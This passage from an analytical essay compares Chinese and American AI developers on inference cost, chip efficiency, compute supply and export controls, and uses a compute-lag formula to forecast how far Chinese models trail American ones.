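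CAISI excluded American models that were much weaker than V4 Pro or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This makes the comparison demanding for DeepSeek, since GPT-5.4 mini was the most cost-competitive American model available. Its overall score of 749 was close to V4 Pro's, and CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved.

The prices help explain why the result varied so much between benchmarks:

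| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro's output tokens were 23 percent cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini's, but that advantage disappears if V4 Pro writes 29 percent more of them. On a short, hard question, 15,000 tokens from V4 Pro would cost 5.2 cents, while 10,000 from GPT-5.4 mini would cost 4.5 cents. For an agent that keeps rereading a long history, V4 Pro's very cheap cached input could easily outweigh the cost of its extra output. DeepSeek can probably offer that input price because its models' KV caches are so small.

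CAISI's numbers are from before the price cut. If DeepSeek cut all three prices by 75 percent, V4 Pro became cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on every benchmark, by 65 to 88 percent.

Chinese developers had no clear cost advantage among stronger models in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared the cost per task of models with nearly equal scores on its index. The comparison includes GPT-5.6 Sol twice, at different levels of reasoning effort.

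| Model | Country | Index score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | US | 61 | $0.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | US | 59 | $0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, second-highest effort | US | 59 | $0.63 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 60 | $0.68 |
| Grok 4.6 | US | 61 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest effort | US | 61 | $0.95 |
| Claude Opus 5 | US | 61 | $1.23 |

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is in the middle. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was in a similar position earlier in the summer, when it had the same index score as a slightly cheaper American model, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2*.

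Even these comparisons can't show which model needs less compute. If Z.ai earns its usual API margin of about 25 percent on GLM-5.3, it spends $0.51 to run the task. If OpenAI earns 50 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower effort, it spends $0.32, and GLM-5.3 is 1.6 times as expensive to run. If OpenAI earns nothing, GLM-5.3 is about a fifth cheaper to run. OpenAI hasn't published its margin on this model or the number of parameters the model uses for each token, which would allow a direct calculation of compute.

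### Muse Ember

Meta's Muse Ember, released in November 2026, is a good test of whether very cheap models are a Chinese specialty. Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, a page that compares the company's models, gives Ember a score of 36 at $0.14 per task. Muse Spark 1.3, at its highest effort, scores 37 and costs $2.39, or 17 times as much. Muse Wonder, Meta's best model, scores 44 and costs $6.95. (The index had changed since September, so these scores and costs can't be compared with the previous table.)

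Most of the cost difference between Ember and Spark comes from token prices. Ember's tokens are about 11 times cheaper on average, and the remaining factor of about 1.6 comes from using fewer tokens or a larger share of the cheaper kinds. Ember also finishes a task in about 4 minutes, compared with 15 for Spark.

An American company with legal access to Nvidia's best chips has made a model about as cheap as many Chinese ones. Its cost of $0.14 is within Rhodium's range for leading Chinese models, though Rhodium's standard task may be easier or harder than the one used for that figure. Developers can evidently build cheap models even when they aren't short of chips.

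But Ember's price is no better a measure of compute than V4 Pro's. Meta has other large businesses and can afford to sell AI at a loss, and Mark Zuckerberg presented the pricing of an earlier Muse model as an attack on competitors' economics. Low margins are as much a reason to doubt the efficiency of Meta's models as that of Chinese models.

### The effect of newer chips

The same model produces very different amounts of output on different chips. To generate a token, a chip must read the parameters it needs from memory. It can use one reading for many users at once, which raises total output but slows the response to each user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from tests of Vera Rubin NVL72, a system of 72 linked chips from the generation after Blackwell. The system generated 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 requests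 at once, or 32 for each user, compared with 804 tokens per second with five requests, or 161 for each user. Total output was 61 times higher when each user got a fifth of the speed, so a figure for tokens per chip means little without the speed per user.

Fast connections between chips also help, especially for mixture-of-experts models, whose experts are spread across many chips. NVIDIA cites an analysis in which its Blackwell-generation GB200 NVL72 system produced over ten times as many tokens per watt as Hopper chips, at a tenth of the cost per token. For the later GB300 version, IT-Online reports that SemiAnalysis measured up to 50 times the output per megawatt and a 35 times lower cost per token.

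The largest of these numbers are best cases, and Nvidia has an interest in promoting them. A B300 does only about 1.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as an H100, so most of even a tenfold gain must come from memory, connections between chips, shorter number formats and software.

A Chinese laboratory can therefore have an efficient model and still run it inefficiently. Suppose its model needs a third as much compute per token as an American rival's, but runs on Hopper chips while the rival's runs on a Blackwell system that produces ten times as many tokens per watt with the same model. The Chinese model would use 3.3 times as much electricity per token, whereas on the same chips it would use a third as much. The disadvantage is probably greater on Huawei's large systems, which are less power-efficient than comparable American ones, as Chan (2026) notes in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan,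 Ph.D*.

Open weights make running a model less dependent on its developer's chips. At least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026). Customers can therefore use a Chinese model on American chips that its developer may not be able to buy.

Counting chips by their arithmetic also understates how fast the capacity to run models is growing. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Jason Li (2026) describes Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li applied this index to data on chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agentic work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold.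 The stock of chips could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agentic work per unit of arithmetic as a year earlier.

This improvement comes largely from the newest systems, so export controls probably keep much of it from Chinese developers. Pilz and Khan's 6-to-1 memory bandwidth ratio may therefore understate the gap in inference capacity. The H20 chips that narrow the bandwidth gap belong to the older Hopper generation and lack the close links of a 72-chip system.

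### Usage and shortages

Low prices have helped Chinese models win many users. OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers can switch between models from different companies. Gordon reports that at one point in mid-July 2026, the five most-used models there were Chinese, as were six of the top ten. In one week that month, Chinese models processed 57 percent of the tokens that American companies used on the site. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase said it had halved its AI spending by moving more of its staff to Kimi and GLM models.

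OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In September 2026 six leading Chinese companies were earning about $10 billion a year from AI, only a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned together. But revenue understates how much people use Chinese models, since the prices are low and other companies can run the models without paying the developer.

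Z.ai put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter in late August and released the weights at the same time. Within 20 days, 26 other companies were offering the model, eight of them at lower prices, and Z.ai's share of the model's tokens had dropped from 88 to 22 percent. Epoch AI estimates that only about 8 percent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. High usage of Chinese models is thus good evidence that they are worth their price, but it doesn't show that Chinese laboratories can serve that many users with their own chips.

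There are several signs that they can't. Azhar and Petrovic write that every laboratory they visited complained of too little compute, and that the shortage limits the deployment of models as well as research. UBS calls computing capacity the main constraint on Chinese providers, because low prices attract demand that they need chips to meet. Feldgoise and colleagues write that China can't make enough advanced chips even for its own companies. Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers, which Huawei built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

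A provider without enough chips has to limit how much its customers use, make them wait or charge them more. The Chinese price increases of 2026 are consistent with a chip shortage, although better models could also have justified higher prices. American companies have shortages too. Microsoft and Anthropic have both said that a lack of compute cost them substantial revenue, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warned in May that demand for long agentic tasks would probably soon outgrow supply.

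The number of tasks a laboratory can serve depends on its efficiency multiplied by its supply of chips, as with effective compute in training. A laboratory can serve more users by moving chips from research, but DeepSeek uses more than 70 percent of its compute for training. A laboratory short of chips can also release its model's weights so that other companies can run the model on their own chips, but those companies then collect most of the revenue.

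## What efficiency does and does not say about strategic position

The strategic value of efficiency depends on what a country wants AI for. Four questions come up most often, and each needs a different measure.

| Question | Measure that answers it |
| --- | --- |
| Who first reaches a dangerous or decisive capability? | Effective compute of the best-equipped developer |
| Who can run more copies of a capable model? | Total inference compute divided by the compute each copy needs |
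| Who can run more experiments? | R&D compute |
| Whose models spread abroad? | Price and openness, once a model is good enough for the job |

Performance per compute is part of the first two answers and affects the fourth through prices. It doesn't settle any of them by itself.

### Who reaches a capability first

Suppose that training a model that can break into well-defended networks takes 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. One developer has 10²⁶ FLOP, a second has 10²⁵ and a third has 10²⁴, and none of them ever gets more. If better methods cut the compute required by a factor of three each year for everyone, the first developer can build the model after 2.1 years, the second after 4.2 and the third after 6.3.

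The access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe brings the capability to the second and third developers, while the performance effect keeps the first one ahead. By the time the second developer has the model, the first can train one that would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods. If the second developer were three times as efficient as the others, it would reach the capability a year sooner but still come second. Efficiency changes the order only if the efficiency advantage is larger than the gap in compute.

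Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first at the developers with the most compute and then spread. The capability lag therefore also measures how long defenders have to prepare. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, gives the example of the makers of the Firefox browser, who fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Claude Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. Such a head start is short, since the best open-weight models were only four months behind in early 2026. According to Epoch AI, that lag amounted to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

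A head start also helps less where attack is easier than defense. Pilz and colleagues give the example of models that predict how proteins behave. Even with a very good model, a defender may not easily find a cure for a toxin that an attacker designed with a slightly worse one.

Some researchers doubt that a lead in compute will continue to give a meaningful advantage. MIT IDE (2026), a research group on the digital economy, argues that each additional dollar of training compute buys less improvement, so "meek" models with modest budgets will approach the best ones. Pilz and colleagues also consider this possible. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has brought almost no benefit on that task since.

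Scores on any fixed test will almost certainly converge in this way, but a small difference in accuracy can still matter a lot for long tasks. On the regression line from earlier, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute scores 95.7 percent when the leader scores 98 percent. In a job with 50 independent steps that must all be right, the leader's model succeeds 36 percent of the time and the other model 11 percent. Small advantages also matter in direct contests, where the reward goes to whoever is better. Pilz and colleagues mention trading and lawsuits, and attacks on computer networks are probably another example.

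### Concentrating compute in one developer

National totals of compute don't show who will be first, because a single developer trains each model. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It argues that neither total is decisive, and that what matters is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the Americans.

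China's chips in the CSIS count are mostly weak: 1.9 million H20s or similar, 1.9 million Huawei Ascends, and 790,000 A800s and H800s. By arithmetic speed, they equal between 500,000 and 1 million B300s. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the same date, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), or roughly 680,000 B300 equivalents. If one Chinese developer had controlled two thirds of the country's chips, it would have had between half as much compute as OpenAI and about the same amount. The CSIS count excludes smuggled and rented chips, which would raise the Chinese figure.

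The argument works in theory, but more than half of that computing power is in Ascend chips, which Chinese companies have mostly kept for inference. CSIS itself expects the approach to fail once a single model needs millions of chips, which it thinks could happen by 2030. Lennart Heim, one of Pilz's co-authors, estimated in 2025 that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. At that rate, matching a cluster of a million B200s would take 3 million 910Cs, nearly four times as many Ascend chips as SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei made in 2025.

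*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, works through a similar case. It puts the US share of the world's advanced AI chips at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, but notes that Google had only about 15 percent, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In its scenario, China starts to merge its efforts in 2026 and puts 10 percent of world compute into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. That company then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, and the scenario has China three to six months behind through 2028. If both sides are equally efficient and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the lag formula gives two to three months, a little less than the scenario assumes.

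China had not merged its laboratories by May 2026, when Azhar and Petrovic found that its compute was divided among many more developers than American compute was. American compute is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and the world's threefold. If both rates continued, OpenAI's share would double in two and a half years, and a Chinese project with 10 percent of the world total would again be well behind.

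Efficiency would matter most if China merged its laboratories into a national project. With a compute gap of only 2 to 1, a project with a compute factor of 3 would have more effective compute than the American leader. It could then move past the frontier if its efficiency came from better methods, but most of an advantage gained through distillation would disappear once it reached the frontier. A merger might also reduce the competition between laboratories that has helped make them efficient.

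### Who can run more copies

Heim thinks a country's total compute matters more than whether its best model matches a rival's. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he compares AI chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many units, develop many products at once or spread its fixed costs over a large output. Similarly, a country short of chips can train one competitive model, because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. But it has too few chips to deploy that model throughout its economy. Heim describes AI systems as virtual employees and writes that the United States, with about ten times as much compute as China, can employ about ten times as many.

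Suppose the United States has 2 million B300 equivalents and China has 200,000. Each country uses half of them for inference, and each chip can run 20 copies of a model at a useful speed. The first row of the table shows Heim's case, in which two models are equally good and need the same compute per copy. The other rows change one or two assumptions.

| Case | US copies | Chinese copies | US advantage |
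| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal models | 20 million | 2 million | 10 to 1 |
| Chinese model needs a third of the compute per copy | 20 million | 6 million | 3.3 to 1 |
| Same, but memory bandwidth is the limit, with a gap of 6 to 1 | 20 million | 10 million | 2 to 1 |
| Equal models, but China uses only 30 percent of its compute for inference | 20 million | 1.2 million | 17 to 1 |

Heim's argument is right about which country has the advantage, but the advantage is tenfold only if both countries run their models equally efficiently. Greater inference efficiency helps China here as much as extra chips would. Training efficiency helps only indirectly, by freeing chips for inference.

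Heim's "ten times" is a loose figure, since a chart in the essay gives the United States 77 percent of world compute and China 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. He also expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but on Epoch AI's index they stayed at least four months behind. That missed forecast doesn't hurt his argument, because it leaves the United States ahead in both quality and quantity.

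Ten times as many copies of a model are worth ten times as much only if there is enough useful work for them. There seems to be enough at present, since Bogaart and colleagues report estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Given that shortage, a country that adds chips can sell or use the tokens they produce. The advantage would shrink if companies were slow to find uses for AI, and Anthropic concedes in its essay that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

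Extra copies of a model also have a military and security use. Pilz and colleagues note that once models are as good at a task as they can usefully be, the side with more inference compute can still run more copies, or run them faster. A defender with more compute could check more software for weaknesses than an attacker using the same model.

### Whose models spread abroad

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks the United States and China are mostly pursuing different goals in AI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a committee of Congress, Chan (2026) said the United States would have the decisive advantage if all that mattered were compute and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can). He said Chinese policymakers care more about using AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories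 and government offices. They have especially emphasized robots, where China has a strong supply chain. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US government's commission on economic and security relations with China, draws the same contrast. The leading American laboratories have concentrated on frontier models that need a great deal of compute, betting that better hardware will produce transformative capabilities. In its April essay, Epoch AI says that some Chinese laboratories may be aiming for a different balance between capability and cost rather than for the frontier.

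At a conference in Beijing, Tang Jie of Z.ai proposed judging models by "Intelligence Efficiency", the gain in intelligence for each unit of resources invested, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. This measure favors Tang's company, which is short of compute. But he didn't use it to claim success, and said at the same event that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed.

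China is doing well on adoption. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, where developers share open-weight models, and that developers have built more new models on top of Chinese models than American ones. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. Chinese models were also the most used on OpenRouter in July 2026. *Virtual Fireside*, from AI Proem, a newsletter on Chinese AI, calls this "a price story, not a capability story".

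That description seems right, and it makes the strategic benefit harder to judge. A developer that releases its weights can't withdraw the model from a foreign user, but it may still gain influence, because programmers who build on Qwen learn its tools and may choose its successor. As Bresnick argues in Fortune, American cloud companies add to this influence, because the data centers behind America's compute advantage also make Chinese models available to customers.

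Heim argued that a shortage of compute would limit China's influence abroad because it would have little capacity to serve foreign customers and few chips to export. Open weights have largely solved the first problem for Chinese developers by letting others supply the compute, but they don't give China more chips to export. A government that wants a complete national AI system, with chips and data centers as well as models, still has to buy the chips, and China has few to spare.

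### Forecasting the lag

Compute and efficiency together give a numerical forecast only for the first question. The bank JPMorganChase recommends tracking leading indicators instead of current capability. The compute ratio is a good leading indicator because developers get chips before they train models on them. The table applies the earlier lag formula, ln(R/M) / ln(G), where R is the compute ratio between the American leader and the Chinese developer and M is the Chinese compute factor. It sets G, the yearly growth factor of the leader's effective compute, at 15, the product of fivefold growth in training compute and a threefold gain from methods.

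| Compute ratio (R) | Lag with M = 1 | Lag with M = 3 | Lag with M = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 7 months | 2 months | None |
| 10 | 10 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 20 | 13 months | 8 months | 6 months |

The middle row is closest to the present ratio between leading developers, and its range of three to ten months covers most published estimates of the current lag. This agreement only weakly supports the formula, because some estimates of M came from measured lags. The choice of G has little effect on the results. If the leader's total compute is the better guide and grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did, G is 12 and every lag is about 9 percent longer.

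Each doubling of the compute ratio adds about three months, and no case in the table puts the Chinese developer ahead. Leading Chinese researchers seem to agree that a Chinese company is unlikely to overtake the American leaders soon. Speakers from Alibaba, Tencent and several start-ups put the chance of it happening within three to five years below 20 percent, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

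Tighter controls would move China toward the bottom row, while more output from Huawei would move it toward the top. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, estimates how far by comparing the compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. Under looser controls, with Chinese firms renting through large American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and then falls. Under strict enforcement and an end to H200 sales, it rises from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 the result depends heavily on Chinese chip factories. The lags below come from applying the formula to Rhodium's ratios, with M fixed at 3 and G at 15.

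| US policy | Chinese chip production | Compute ratio in 2030 | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looser | Grows slowly | 5 | 2 months |
| Looser | Grows quickly | 3 | None |
| Tighter | Grows slowly | 17 | 8 months |
| Tighter | Grows quickly | 5 | 2 months |

National ratios aren't the same as ratios between leading developers, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the lags. Tighter controls add more than five months to the US lead if Chinese chip production grows slowly, and about two months if it grows quickly.

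Chan cites plans to produce 750,000 of Huawei's newest Ascend chips and 500,000 chips from its rival Cambricon in 2026. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's output, measured in total computing power, is 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Both can be true, because American compute is growing so fast that Huawei can expand its output every year and still fall further behind.

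There is little reason to expect the ratio to narrow soon, given current investment. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI buildout at 15 to 20 percent of American investment, so the United States is investing five to nearly seven times as much. AI Futures Project estimated that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 percent more than it would without the controls. If that estimate is still roughly right, the American advantage in new compute is around 8 to 11 times.

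New restrictions can take effect fairly quickly, because most of the chips in use at any time are recent. Suppose R is 10 and American compute triples in a year. If Chinese compute only doubles, R rises to 15, and with an M of 3 the lag grows from five months to seven. If Chinese companies got no new chips, R would reach 30 within the year.

Early signs after the November rule point to tighter supply. On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in the region. But Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between its two scenarios.

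Policy can change M as well as R. Ending distillation could add five months to the lag, which is more than it would grow if the compute ratio doubled. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months and names export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. The formula gives a nine-month lag when the compute ratio is 20 and M is about 2.6, so a lag that long is plausible without any collapse in Chinese efficiency.

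### Anthropic's scenarios and their critics

Anthropic's essay describes two versions of 2028. In the first, the US government has stopped chip smuggling, rented access to chips, and distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. Democracies set the rules for AI, and China doesn't get the capabilities American laboratories release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the US government has left those routes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China has adopted them faster than the United States has its own, and Chinese data centers with older chips serve much of the developing world.

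Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because they would restrict Chinese laboratories that it competes with, several of which it has accused of copying its models. Nvidia, which argues against tighter controls, has an equally clear interest in selling chips to China. These interests do not make either company's argument wrong, but they are a good reason to check the numbers.

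With a G of 15, a 12-month lead requires the American leader to have 15 times the effective compute of its Chinese rival. Anthropic cites a study that puts the US compute advantage at about 11 times if restrictions tighten, and Rhodium's strictest case reaches 17 times. The lower end of Anthropic's range is thus achievable if Chinese laboratories also lose their entire efficiency advantage.

A 24-month lead requires a 225-fold gap. Compute alone won't produce that, so Chinese developers would also have to miss out on new methods. If the compute ratio is 11, efficiency is equal in 2026, and American methods then improve threefold a year for two years while Chinese methods stand still, the lag would reach about 20 months. Such a complete separation is very unlikely, so the upper end of the range is better read as a hope than as a forecast. Chinese laboratories invent methods of their own, and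 researchers everywhere read the same papers.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the premise that a lead would be decisive. It argues that there is no point at which one side wins at AI, and that competitors can and will copy whatever the leader builds. It notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. It also argues that denying China compute hasn't preserved the lead, since the gap between frontier models fell from 12–14 months to two or three while the controls got stricter.

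The last claim is weaker than it looks. Most measurements from 2026 give a longer lag than two or three months. A lag in months can also shrink because everyone is progressing faster, even if the ratio of effective compute stays the same. With a compute ratio of 10 and an M of 3, the formula gives nine months when effective compute grows fivefold a year and five months when it grows 15-fold. The controls also had large gaps throughout the period, so the record provides little evidence of what strict controls would do.

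Other critics say that controls strengthen China's chip industry. According to Rhodium, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and his allies argue that tighter controls would speed up China's path to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programs years before the controls and that Chinese chipmakers are still far behind.

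Chan's testimony supports part of each position. He concludes that American controls slow Chinese AI in the near term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. China has been building a chip industry for decades, but he credits two rounds of controls with pushing the effort "into high gear". Chinese companies supplied about 41 percent of the country's AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia alone held 90 percent or more before 2023. The controls guaranteed Huawei and Cambricon customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

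How much weight to give each effect depends largely on when AI becomes powerful enough to be decisive. If that happens by 2028, a few months of lead could matter more than a stronger Huawei in the 2030s. AI Futures Project favors strict enforcement but says that China would be in a strong position if the crucial period came in the 2030s.

Anthropic also argues that a large lead would make AI safer, because laboratories in a close race feel pressure to release models without enough testing. The policy implication, according to Rhodium, is that if frontier AI is dangerous enough for American laboratories to slow down, they can do so without losing their lead only if China slows down too. A five-month pause would erase a five-month lead unless the controls held China back.

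### Experiments and AI-run research

R&D compute is the most direct measure of how many experiments a laboratory can run. A good researcher can choose better experiments, but testing a given method at a given scale takes a fairly fixed amount of compute.

AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much research talent can make up for scarce compute. In its model, a laboratory with 1,000 times as much talent, all as good as the best human researchers, would progress only 25 times as fast, because researchers would be waiting for compute to test their ideas. The group argues that on this scale, a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers".

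That last step is too strong. The simplest formula that fits the result is

speed of progress = talent^0.47 × compute^0.53,

with both inputs measured relative to a rival laboratory. It assumes that doubling both inputs doubles the speed. Twice the talent then makes progress 1.4 times as fast, and four times the talent makes it 1.9 times as fast, which is quite noticeable. Ten times the compute still does more, at 3.4 times.

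Automated research would change this calculation because automated researchers run on chips, so both inputs would grow with compute. A laboratory with ten times the chips could run ten times as many automated researchers and give them ten times as much compute for experiments. Under the formula, its progress would be 10 times as fast, rather than 3.4 times. The formula is crude, and ideas probably get harder to find as a field advances. But it shows why, once AI does most of the research, total compute could matter more and human talent, one of China's strengths, could matter less.

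Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" as models help to build their successors. In April, Epoch AI called AI-run research a wildcard. It judged the gains up to then perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. In December, Rhodium wrote that models able to build their successors without human help were not yet possible but might be near. In Rhodium's view, the central disagreement behind the debate over controls is whether such models would give the leader a decisive advantage or only continue the current trend.

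If automated research does favor the leader, M will no longer stay constant. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year on both sides, the compute ratio is 10, and M starts at 3. The leader's methods improve tenfold a year, but only enough of that progress spreads for the follower's methods to improve fivefold, so M halves every year. Over two years, the lag at the leader's new pace grows from about four months to eight, while the gap in effective compute grows from 3.3-fold to 13-fold. The lag in months therefore understates how far the follower has fallen behind.

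It is uncertain how far methods would spread between the two countries. AI Futures Project describes secrets about methods as leaky and says companies in both countries constantly learn from each other. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories use American models in their own research, so selling a powerful research model to the public would speed up both sides. American laboratories would keep more of the benefit if they reserved such models for their own staff.

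How efficiently models run would also matter more, because it would determine how many AI researchers each chip could support. If a Chinese laboratory's models needed a third as much compute per copy as an American laboratory's, a tenfold gap in chips would become a 3.3-fold gap in AI researchers, though the gap in compute for experiments would still be tenfold. By the same formula, the American laboratory would make progress about six times as fast as the Chinese one, compared with ten times if both laboratories' models needed the same compute per copy.
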